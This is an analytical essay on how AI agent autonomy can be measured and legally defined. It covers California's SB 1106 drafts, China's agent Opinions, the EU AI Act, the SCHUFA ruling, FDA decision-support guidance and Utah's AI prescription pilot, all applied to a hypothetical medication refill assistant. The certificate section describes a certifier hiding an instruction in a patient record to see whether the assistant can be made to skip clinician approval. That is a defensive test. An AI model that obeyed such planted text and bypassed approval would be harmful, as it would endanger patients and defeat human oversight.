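For the customers' agents, Anthropic had Claude classify each tool call. Claude classified 73% as involving a person in some way and only 0.8% as irreversible. Manual checks found that it sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when none was involved, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper limit. Anthropic also says the estimate could be too low if a customer has a person review the agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot see. Claude also scored each call's autonomy from 1 to 10 without fixed criteria. The scores are useful for comparing groups of calls, but a court could not use them to assign a legal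 level.

A company can use its own logs to measure how often users approve, refuse or interrupt, and how long an agent runs between those moments. It can't tell from them whether an approver understood the request, and they cover only that company's products. The results also depend on default settings. During the study, Claude Code required manual approval by default. It later switched to having a model review actions by default, which would probably raise the rate of automatic approval even if users' preferences stayed the same. The Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions, as does a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from around 235,000 people. Such samples could exclude an agent that starts at night with nobody present, like configuration E.

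Outsiders can collect some data without a company's help. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools that developers had written for agents. Based on downloads, it estimated that tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein could not observe whether agents called the tools after they were downloaded. He also stresses that an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, not its tools. The method could show a medical regulator that prescribing tools were spreading, but not whether clinics required approval before agents used them.

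A regulator could ask for more specific records for a single deployment. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) proposes a score for supply-chain agents that combines how often an agent takes the initiative with how far it controls decisions. It warns that nobody can guarantee an agent will stay within its intended range, because language models' outputs vary and new tasks arise. It therefore recommends measuring autonomy continuously while the agent runs.

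*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) holds that an agent whose reviewers approve everything as a formality has a higher autonomy level in practice than its configuration indicates. To support a claim of human approval, the financial profile calls for evidence of how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and what the screen shows them about the consequences. The paper also suggests testing reviewers with proposals that are wrong but cannot take effect. A clinic could show a clinician an order with the wrong dose, block it from reaching the pharmacy, and see whether the clinician noticed the error.

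### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate that caps the level at which an agent may operate. To obtain one, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This is modelled on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The autonomy case would set out what must be true for the agent to stay at or below a given level, the evidence for this, and the conditions under which the argument holds.

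The certificate's issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. If the issuer's tests did not support the developer's case, the issuer would ask the developer to revise the agent or the case. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

An assisted evaluation is a poor test for certifying an agent's autonomy level because it measures how little help the agent needs to do well, while the certificate has to establish that the agent will not exceed a certain level. An issuer assessing configuration C would need to know whether an order can ever leave without approval, and the best way to find out is to try to make that happen. The issuer could leave an approval request unanswered, which would expose any automatic reply like the one AutoGen allows. It could also hide an instruction in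 a patient's record to test whether the assistant can be made to skip the approval.

Many products would also be awkward to certify at a single maximum level. Staufer and colleagues placed ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research" at levels 3 to 5 in the same product, so a certificate for the whole product would state level 5 even for a customer who only uses chat. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that certification should be specific to a task, so that permission to compare products does not include permission to buy them. The certification it proposes would test whether an agent stays within its authorised limits and leaves a record that others can review, with stricter standards for irreversible actions. A clinic might then need one certificate for summarising records and another for sending orders.

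A new environment could void a certificate, just as a new tool could. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, where it may divide work with its user differently. The developer would have to submit an updated agent and case, although the issuer could process minor updates faster.

They do not define a minor update, though that definition would determine how often a certificate needs renewing. Anthropic says Claude Code's efficiency improves daily. If every change to such a product required a new certificate, each certificate would last about a day, and an issuer whose tests took three weeks would always be certifying a version that customers no longer used. If only a new model or tool required one, renewals would be less frequent, but a changed prompt could alter when the agent asks for help without triggering a renewal. Certifying an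 agent that browses the web is also difficult because its environment changes whenever websites do.

Continuous monitoring could show when an agent needs to be tested again. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes certificates that a platform checks against live data from the agent. It acknowledges that the design still lacks a formal procedure for renewing a certificate, revoking it after an accident, or deciding what the agent may do while the certificate is suspended. A clinic that had stopped processing refills by hand would need to know what its agent could still do during a suspension.

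A vendor could avoid constant renewals by freezing the version it sells to clinics and applying for a new certificate once or twice a year. The clinics would then run older software and might wait longer for security fixes. An issuer could instead certify a control outside the agent. If the clinic's ordering system rejected every order without a clinician's signature, and the assistant had no way to sign, the vendor could update the model every day without affecting that control. The certificate would need renewal only when the ordering system or its access rules changed. The regulator would still need the clinic's records to check whether clinicians read what they signed.

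## How have lawmakers tried to define an AI agent?

Lawmakers who have written about AI agents have not adopted any of the numbered autonomy scales. In 2026, a California senator proposed a statutory definition of "agentic artificial intelligence", and three Chinese agencies issued a policy document on agents. The European Union applies its general AI law to agents without defining them. These texts set different boundaries, and most do not clearly distinguish a refill assistant that asks before sending an order from one that doesn't.

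### The June text of California's SB 1106

Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1106 in February 2026 to make data brokers, firms that trade in personal information, process deletion requests more often. *Data brokers* (2026), a page on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, records that the Senate passed it 39 to 0 on 19 May. Cabaldon replaced the bill's contents on 11 June, when it was already in the Assembly. The Assembly's analysis lists the unanimous Senate vote at the top, but senators were voting on the data broker bill and had not yet considered how to define an agent.

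The June text defined agentic AI as "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output depends partly on chance, that meets three conditions. It had to be capable of all of them, alone or together with other agentic AI:

- It works towards a multistep or abstract objective by dividing it into tasks, or delegating them, as it goes along.
- It carries out actions or tasks, runs code externally, uses outside tools, makes purchases, or gets into accounts that require a login.
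- It "egresses", or leaves, the network or shell of the AI system, its user or its principal.

A shell is a program that passes typed commands to a computer's operating system, so it is unclear what leaving one would involve. The drafters may have meant the closed environment in which an agent runs.

The text also excluded any system that both responded only to a user's direct prompts and instructions and had no ability to access a shell or send data out of its network. A chatbot that searches the web would not qualify for this exclusion, because its searches send data out of the network. But it would still fall outside the definition if it never divided an objective into tasks.

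The definition had little legal effect at this stage. The bill required California's Office of Emergency Services to cover agentic AI in its recommendations on threats to critical infrastructure. It also added the definition to a law on disclosing training data, without changing anyone's duties under that law.

### Does an agent that stays inside a hospital escape?

Configuration A of the refill assistant, which answers a clinician's question, fails the first two conditions. B fills in a draft order, which is probably an action, but it makes a single tool call and doesn't divide an objective into tasks. C, D and E run an execution loop and meet the first two conditions, so whether they count as agentic AI depends on the third.

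Suppose a hospital runs configuration D on its own computers. The model, the patient records, the ordering system and the hospital pharmacy share one network, and the assistant has no access to a shell. It orders drugs for patients without a clinician's approval. Because nothing it does leaves the network, it fails the third condition, and on the most natural reading of the June text it is not agentic AI. Configuration E would be excluded for the same reason, even though it also picks the patients and works at night. If a small clinic ran the same software and sent its orders over the internet to an independent pharmacy, that assistant would be covered, although the danger to patients does not explain the difference.

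A regulator could argue that the word "capable" brings the hospital's system back under the definition, because the software could reach the internet if someone opened the hospital's firewall. That reading is too broad, because it would also cover configuration A, which only answers questions but whose model could send orders if someone gave it a different scaffold. California law already defines AI as an "engineered or machine-based system", which suggests that a court should judge the system as the hospital has set it up, including the firewall.

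The regulator might have a stronger argument based on the words "network of the AI system". Many hospitals divide their networks into separate zones for security, so if the assistant ran in one zone and the ordering system in another, each order would arguably leave the assistant's network. A hospital that had taken this extra security measure would then be running agentic AI, while a hospital using the same assistant on an undivided network would not.

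The condition gives equally odd results when a vendor hosts the model. The scaffold must then send patient records out of the hospital to get a reply, so C and D would probably meet the third condition before ordering anything. A hospital could avoid sending records out by downloading a model and running it locally, with the same tools and still without approval.

Approval makes no difference in the June text. The first condition mentions an AI that modifies its behaviour according to outcomes instead of the user's consent, but only as something the condition "may include". C and D therefore get the same answer on the same network.

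### The objections and two alternative wordings

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, said it would support SB 1106 if legislators changed the bill's definition of agentic AI. It wrote that the bill would be the first federal or state law to define the term. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out CAIDP's three objections.

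CAIDP first objected to the word "stochastic". It describes today's large language models, but companies are also exploring hybrids that combine them with older techniques, and an agent that did not depend on chance could be just as dangerous. An enforcement agency would also have to establish how stochastic a system was before any duty applied, which is a problem even for language models. A developer can set one to pick the most probable next word every time, which removes most of the chance from its output. The developer could then argue that the product was no longer stochastic, even though the refill assistant would still send orders without approval.

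The second objection was that a system had to meet all three conditions. An agent that carried out tasks and used outside services by itself would be exempt because it did not also leave the network. The hospital's configuration D supports this objection.

Finally, CAIDP objected that some details were too narrow or would soon be out of date, especially network egress and the references to purchases and accounts that need a login. It is right about egress, because the definition required it. The objection is weaker for purchases and accounts, because the second condition listed them as alternatives to the much wider phrase "executing actions or tasks", so an outdated example there would not have excluded any system.

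CAIDP proposed joining the conditions with "or", so that any one of three activities would be enough: planning and carrying out tasks towards a goal with little or no human intervention, working towards an objective by dividing it into tasks, or carrying out actions with outside tools. But the proposal applied only to AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents". The hospital's configuration D would still not be covered, this time because it consists of one agent. E would be covered because it delegates to other agents. So would two agents that only searched medical journals for a doctor, because they use outside tools. The proposal closes one gap in the June text but opens another that may be larger, since a single agent with many tools can do a great deal.

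The committee's analysis agreed that the June definition was "neither simple nor broad". It offered broader sample wording without recommending it outright. The sample defines agentic AI as a system of one or more agents that can "autonomously or semi-autonomously" divide up tasks, adapt to changing conditions, and select, direct or execute actions to achieve complex objectives. Outside tools, systems and services appear only as examples.

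This wording would cover C, D and E wherever they run, because "one or more agents" includes the single agent that CAIDP's version omitted, and there is no network condition. It excludes A. It probably excludes B too, because one tool call hardly counts as dividing up tasks and adapting. But if the clinic let B look up three records before drafting the order, B would seem to qualify, even though a clinician still had to sign everything it produced.

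The sample also leaves its main terms open to interpretation. It defines agentic AI in terms of "agents" but does not define an agent. A vendor might argue that renewing one prescription is not a "complex objective". The vaguest term is "semi-autonomously", which could describe almost any software that does part of a job by itself. That vagueness is tolerable in an umbrella term, but a rule about who may send a prescription would need to be much more precise.

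### The July text and the end of the bill

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill by 12 votes to none on 1 July, with a replacement definition supplied by Cabaldon. To count as agentic AI, a system now had to be able to pursue multistep or abstract goals by independently dividing them into tasks or delegating them, adjusting its behaviour to the results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent". It also had to be able to "act in the world", such as by running code, using tools, buying things or accessing accounts that require a login.

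The replacement dealt with most of CAIDP's complaints. It dropped the word "stochastic" and no longer required network egress. The hospital's configuration D now meets the main definition because it uses tools and logs in to the ordering system.

Consent also became part of the test, which makes configuration C hard to classify. C adjusts its plan many times without asking anyone. It reads a kidney test, changes the dose and looks up another drug, then waits for a clinician's consent to the order. C is agentic AI if the phrase refers to the steps along the way, but not if it refers to the action that affects the patient. A vendor could reasonably defend either reading, so it is unclear whether an approval step takes a product out of the definition.

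The exclusion survived with only small changes and still covered a system that "only responds to direct prompts and instructions from the user" and has no network egress or shell access. In the hospital, D starts work only when a clinician asks it to handle a request, stays on the internal network, and has no shell. A vendor could therefore concede that D meets the definition and then claim the exclusion. One could fairly reply that D does much more than respond to a prompt, since it chooses every step that follows, but the text does not settle the question. The case for excluding E is weaker because a timer starts it, so the July text might separate D from E inside a hospital, which few published autonomy scales do.

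The definition also ended mid-phrase. In both places where the bill inserted it, the last example of acting in the world was "operating outside its own", with no noun after it. The missing word may have been "network" or "environment". The mistake would probably have changed few cases, since this was only one example among several, but a court might have had to guess the missing word.

California's Department of Technology already keeps an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. The committee also used the definition in the July text to add agentic AI to that inventory. For each system, the inventory would have described the decisions the system could make or support, the alternatives, and any measures against risks such as bias and security flaws.

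On 5 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills, put SB 1106 on its suspense file, a list of bills that it decides together at one hearing. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists SB 1106 as "Hold in committee", without explanation. The committee passed another bill on automated decision systems the same day, so it was not rejecting AI legislation in general. Ordinary bills had to pass both houses by the end of August. SB 1106 therefore failed for the session, and a legislator would have to introduce the definition again.

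### China's Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology jointly issued a document whose title translates roughly as *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Xinhua, the state news agency, calls it a set of "implementation guidelines" in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full unofficial translation.

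The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The bilingual version published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, has nearly the same English wording, and its Chinese text also puts a single word for "autonomous" before the whole list. An agent therefore seems to need all five abilities and to exercise each of them autonomously.

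The document does not specify how autonomous an ability must be. Configuration A perceives text and interacts with a clinician but executes nothing, so it falls outside the definition. D and E execute orders without approval and are the clearest cases. C decides on a dose by itself but does not send the order by itself, and the definition does not settle whether a system qualifies if it is autonomous in one of the five respects but not in another. The memory criterion is also open to dispute. If D started afresh with each patient and kept nothing afterwards, the vendor could claim that it had no memory. A regulator could answer that D retains its earlier steps while it works on a request.

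An official's remarks suggest that the agencies intend a wide reading. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the official gives mobile phone assistants as an example of agent products. The official also lists leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks, and attributes them to two separate features of agents, their high autonomy and their high level of permissions.

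The most useful part of the Opinions for a sectoral regulator is the sixth item, on decision-making authority. It calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may make autonomously

Users must keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The agent must not go beyond what its user has authorised.

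These tiers classify decisions, whereas researchers' autonomy scales classify whole agents. One agent can make decisions in all three tiers during a single task. In the clinic, the clinician alone might choose a new drug, while the assistant might need authorisation to send a refill but choose by itself which pharmacy to ask about stock. A regulator who adopted that division would permit C and have good grounds to object to D.

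The Opinions do not themselves assign any decision to a tier. They also leave unclear whether a standing instruction counts as authorisation. If it does, a clinician could authorise the assistant once, in January, to send all routine refills for the year, and D could satisfy the middle tier without anyone looking at an individual order. It is also unclear whether the "user" of the refill assistant is the clinician who runs it or the patient who takes the drug. The right to a final say also raises a timing problem. D's log and stop button give the clinician a final say only until the pharmacy hands over the medicine, and E may have finished its work before any clinician arrives.

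The eleventh item bases the strictness of regulation on where people use an agent and what its effects could be. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses are permissible. They can impose filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, rules set by platforms and industry self-regulation.

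The item does not list the sensitive sectors, but medicine is very likely one of them, because another item supports mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, the media and public security. The document also encourages developers to build medical agents for diagnosis, treatment plans and the management of medicines, so a Chinese hospital that wanted a refill assistant would find both encouragement and a warning in it.

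### Do the Opinions bind anyone?

The Opinions do not appear to impose enforceable duties on firms. The translated text sets no effective date and no fine for ignoring them. Most items are tasks for the authorities, such as accelerating research into rules, developing standards and exploring registration platforms. Even the item on decision-making authority calls for boundaries without setting them. Under the Opinions, the authorities will apply filing, testing and recalls in accordance with laws and regulations, so a regulator would need a legal basis elsewhere to order a recall.

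The Cyberspace Administration's official describes the document as a measure for carrying out the "AI+" initiative, a State Council policy of August 2025 that aims to spread AI through the economy. Asked what would happen next, the official said that the three agencies would work with others on technology, applications and governance, but did not mention enforcement. A briefing by the research firm Trivium China, *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), calls the document "high-level opinions" that prepare for a policy framework. The document still matters because Chinese agencies will probably write their later rules along the same lines, and a firm that wants a good relationship with its regulator has reason to follow it early.

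The claim that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026 seems to confuse them with another document. *China*, a regulatory overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives that date for the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, which concern AI that imitates human company and emotion. The mistake is understandable because the same three agencies issued those measures in April, together with two others.

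On 1 July, TC260, the committee that prepares China's cybersecurity standards, published separate security guidelines for people and organisations that deploy agents, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. This may be why Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, counts agents among three regulatory developments that month. But the TC260 guidelines are not binding either. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, documents in the same series give practical guidance and are not regulations.

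### "Varying levels of autonomy" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, describes this autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention.

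In its 2025 guidelines on the definition, the European Commission reads the phrase as excluding only systems that people operate entirely manually. A system is independent enough if it generates the output by itself, even when a person enters the input. Configuration A does this when a clinician pastes in a medication list and the model writes an answer, so all five configurations are AI systems.

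California's general definition of AI has a similar phrase, describing AI as a system "that varies in its level of autonomy". According to the committee's analysis, legislators adapted the definition mainly from the one the OECD adopted in 2023, which the EU's wording also closely resembles. Read literally, California's phrase would require each system's autonomy to change, as it does in a product with several permission modes, but legislators probably did not intend this.

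The Commission treats an agent as an AI system, often built on a general-purpose model, that falls under the Act's ordinary rules and not in a separate category. The EU therefore doesn't have to define an agent, and a vendor gains nothing by arguing that its product isn't one. Nor does C move into a stricter class just because the clinic removes the approval step and turns it into D.

A system's class depends mainly on its intended purpose. The Act treats AI as high-risk in certain regulated products and in a list of uses that includes hiring and credit. It exempts systems within the listed uses if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment that a person will make. An agent that sorted job applications by arrival date might qualify, but one that profiled the applicants could not, because the exemption never applies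 to a listed system that profiles people.

This exemption comes closer than the definition to separating an assistant from a system that decides. It depends on how much the system influences a decision, not on the number of steps or tools in itself. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover this part of the Act. Such guidelines can explain how the existing classes apply to an agent, but they cannot create a new class for agents. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation of the Act.

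### The OECD's two descriptions

After comparing academic definitions, the OECD described both "AI agent" and "agentic AI" in a February 2026 working paper. The Californian committee quoted these descriptions when it drafted its sample wording. Under these descriptions, an AI agent can perceive and act on its environment "with a degree of autonomy", using tools where necessary to achieve specific goals and adapting to changes. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and work together on complex objectives over long periods, with minimal human supervision and in less predictable surroundings.

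C, D and E are AI agents under the first description. B is doubtful, because filling in a form is a small action on its environment and B hardly adapts to anything. Only E could be agentic AI, because it alone delegates to other agents. Even E might not qualify, because a clinic's ordering system is a fairly predictable environment.

The OECD wrote these descriptions to give researchers and officials a shared vocabulary, and they suit that purpose. They cause problems when legislators borrow the terms. The OECD and CAIDP used "agentic AI" to mean a group of agents, but Cabaldon and the committee also used it for single systems. A state that copied the Californian duties and the OECD's meaning of the term would leave configuration D out of its inventory.

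### The refill assistant under each text

No court or regulator has applied any of these texts to a system like the refill assistant, so the entries below are interpretations. "Unclear" means the wording supports both answers.

| Text | A: answers | B: drafts | C: asks before sending | D: sends, can be stopped | E: also starts and delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1106, June text | No | No | Only if it leaves the network or shell | Only if it leaves the network or shell | Only if it leaves the network or shell |
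| CAIDP's alternative | No | No | No, if it is a single agent | No, if it is a single agent | Yes |
| Committee's sample wording | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 1106, July text | No | No | Unclear | Yes, unless the exclusion applies | Yes |
| China's Opinions | No | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, if it has memory | Yes, if it has memory |
| OECD, "AI agent" | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
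| OECD, "agentic AI" | No | No | No | No | Probably |
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions differ most on C and D, the two configurations a medical regulator would most want to tell apart. No text in the table has a clear "no" for C and a clear "yes" for D. The July text and the Chinese definition come closest, but both leave C uncertain.

### How the definitions meet the four requirements

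An enforceable definition has to let a firm know in advance whether it is covered, rest on evidence that a regulator can obtain, give the same result whatever labels the firm uses, and still work as technology changes. The EU's definition of an AI system does well on the first requirement, since almost anyone who sells a product built on a language model can tell that it is covered. They can tell because the definition covers everything from A to E, which also means it doesn't help anyone determine whether a product is a tool or an agent.

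The Californian drafts give firms less certainty. Under the June draft, a vendor would need to know how each customer had arranged its network, and under the July draft, which kind of "consent" counted. China's five abilities are harder still to apply, because a firm cannot work out how much autonomy in memory or interaction is enough.

The rejected network condition was in some ways the easiest part of any of these lawmakers' definitions to check. Once everyone agrees where a network ends, an inspector can use a firewall's settings and traffic records to establish whether a system's messages leave it. But whether messages leave a network has little to do with whether a patient receives the wrong drug. The July text's requirement that a system adjust its behaviour without waiting for consent is closer to what matters, and logs of tool calls and approvals could supply the evidence. Phrases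 such as "minimal human supervision" and "semi-autonomously" don't specify anything an inspector could count.

All the texts describe functions, so a vendor could not escape them by renaming its agent a copilot. But a cosmetic change to the product could be enough to fall outside some of them. SB 1106 excludes systems that only respond to direct prompts. A vendor could replace E's nightly timer with a button, have a receptionist press it at closing time, and claim that every run now began with a user's instruction. CAIDP's proposal and the OECD's second description both require multiple agents, but engineers can often combine several agents into one with more tools, and the clinic's patients would notice no difference.

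The June text would have become outdated soonest, since "stochastic", "egress" and "shell" all describe current software. Cabaldon's replacement removed "stochastic" from the definition and kept "egress" and "shell" only in the exclusion. The Chinese, EU and OECD wordings name no particular technology and should last longer, though partly because they leave so much undecided.

The Chinese tiers of decision-making authority perform differently from the Chinese definition. As written, they fail the first two requirements, because a firm cannot know which tier a decision belongs to and an inspector has nothing to check. A medical regulator could fix this by placing one decision, such as sending a refill order, in the tier that needs authorisation and requiring a separate authorisation for each order. The clinic would then know that C was allowed and D was not. An inspector could compare the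 orders sent with the approvals recorded, and neither the clinic nor the inspector would have to decide whether the refill assistant was an agent.

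## How do sectoral laws limit machine decisions without defining agents?

Laws on data protection, medicine, finance and employment already limit what machines may decide, and none of the rules below depends on whether a system is an agent. Each rule covers a kind of decision, such as refusing a loan or dismissing a worker, and attaches legal consequences if people play too small a part in it. Some of these rules are older than today's AI agents, so courts and regulators have applied them before.

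### Data protection and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation can still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

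The word "solely" leaves a way around the rule, because one company can calculate a score and leave another to make the formal decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on that arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that sells lenders scores predicting how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

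The CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. On the third condition, a German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Because the score played "a determining role" in whether someone got credit, producing it was itself an automated decision.

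The judges worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The lender would have to explain its refusal but could not, because lenders generally do not know how the agency reached the score.

The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Credit scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful in the EU unless one of the exceptions covers it. The judgment left the German court to decide whether Germany's scoring law validly authorised the practice. That court had already expressed serious doubts because the law regulated the use of scores, not their creation.

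SCHUFA's software calls no tools, runs no execution loop and changes nothing outside itself, so a rule that applied only to agents would not have covered it. Article 22 covers it because of what happens to the loan applicant.

A practical weakness of the ruling is that whether a score counts as a decision depends on what someone else does with it. Suppose one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, while another treats the score as a minor factor and interviews every applicant. The same score would be a decision when SCHUFA sent it to the first bank and probably not when SCHUFA sent it to the second, and SCHUFA might not know how each bank uses it. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the judges relied on the German court's statement that lenders draw "strongly" on the score. The judges did not specify how heavily a lender must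 rely on it.

### The US test for clinical decision support

US law limits medical software through the definition of a medical device. In 2016 Congress changed that definition to exclude some software that advises clinicians, so this software is not regulated as a device. Vendors can still sell advisory software that falls outside the exclusion, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it and may first require them to show that it is safe and effective.

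The agency explains its reading of the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that does not bind anyone. Software has to meet all four criteria in the statute:

- **Inputs:** it does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- **Information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
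- **Recommendation:** it supports or advises a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- **Independent review:** it is intended to let the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Under the recommendation criterion, the software must not replace or direct the professional's judgement. Software that lists treatments meets this criterion, but software that instructs the professional to give one treatment does not. The FDA makes an allowance when only one option is clinically appropriate. For example, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single antibiotic for a clinician to consider, if the software meets the other criteria.

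The independent review criterion is the most directly relevant to autonomy. The agency recommends that vendors satisfy it by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the information the software needs, and describing in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The output should show how the software applied its logic to the patient and whether any data were missing.

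This reflects the FDA's concern about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A clinician may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because the software did not raise an alert. The agency considers the bias worse under time pressure, so software for critical, urgent decisions fails the criterion. The agency also considers the software's level of automation but provides no scale for measuring it. The law firm Covington says in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

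The criterion can be demanding. In one of the agency's examples, a program ranks authorised treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies. The clinician has the time and training to assess the studies, can see which parts of the patient's record the program used, and is free to choose any treatment on the list. The program is still a device because the vendor does not supply the full study reports and the program does not identify the studies that best match the patient.

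This program would rank near the bottom of most autonomy scales because a person makes every decision. The FDA would still regulate it because that person lacks the information needed to disagree with the program.

Language models fit this test awkwardly. A vendor can describe in general terms how a developer trained a model, but it usually cannot trace an answer to particular training data. A model can explain its advice, but the explanation may not match how it produced the advice. The guidance offers little help with these problems and barely mentions AI, although Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the agency's commissioner as saying that the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI.

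### Illinois's limits on AI therapy

Illinois chose to prohibit certain uses outright. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. A professional may not let AI do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate with clients in a therapeutic way
- detect emotions or mental states
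- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval

Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes sessions. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 for each violation. The Act's stated purpose is to protect therapy seekers from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems.

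The Act allows AI to draft a treatment plan if a therapist reviews and approves it, but has no equivalent exception for conversations between AI and clients. A chatbot can therefore break the law by giving a client one therapeutic reply, even if it uses no tools. An agent that spends forty steps reading case notes and then drafts a plan is lawful if a therapist approves the plan after review. A general law on agents would probably treat this agent more strictly than the chatbot.

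Ash, an AI therapy app, responded to the Act by blocking users in Illinois. Other companies may instead call their chatbots wellness coaches, because the Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The state would then have to prove that the conversations amount to therapy.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewal

Utah has tested a real system that closely resembles the refill assistant. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved US programme of its kind. A patient picks a drug from a list of earlier prescriptions and answers clinical questions, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). The system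 then either approves the renewal or refers the patient to a doctor.

State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah had to relax its rules for Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the waiver to 12 months and to the activities in Doctronic's proposal. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and report each month how often its system and the doctors agreed. Injured patients keep all their legal remedies. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

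Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic's system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot issue new prescriptions, handle controlled drugs or change a treatment plan. Human involvement decreases in stages. In phase one a doctor reviews every decision before it reaches a pharmacy, and in phase two the review would come afterwards, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can issue renewals by itself, and that reviewers later sample about 10% of prescriptions.

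TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. These doubtful renewals made up about 6.5% of all requests. Without prior review, they would have gone to a pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

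The 91% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the doctors based their judgement on information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug, the system and the doctor could both miss it. In May the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which would reduce this problem. The office had reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the trial, but 72% of a small number of carefully reviewed cases cannot reveal much about rare errors.

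In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Its members said that nobody had consulted them and that renewing a prescription requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. The state refused, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That reason applies to phase one but not to the later phases, which are the purpose of the trial.

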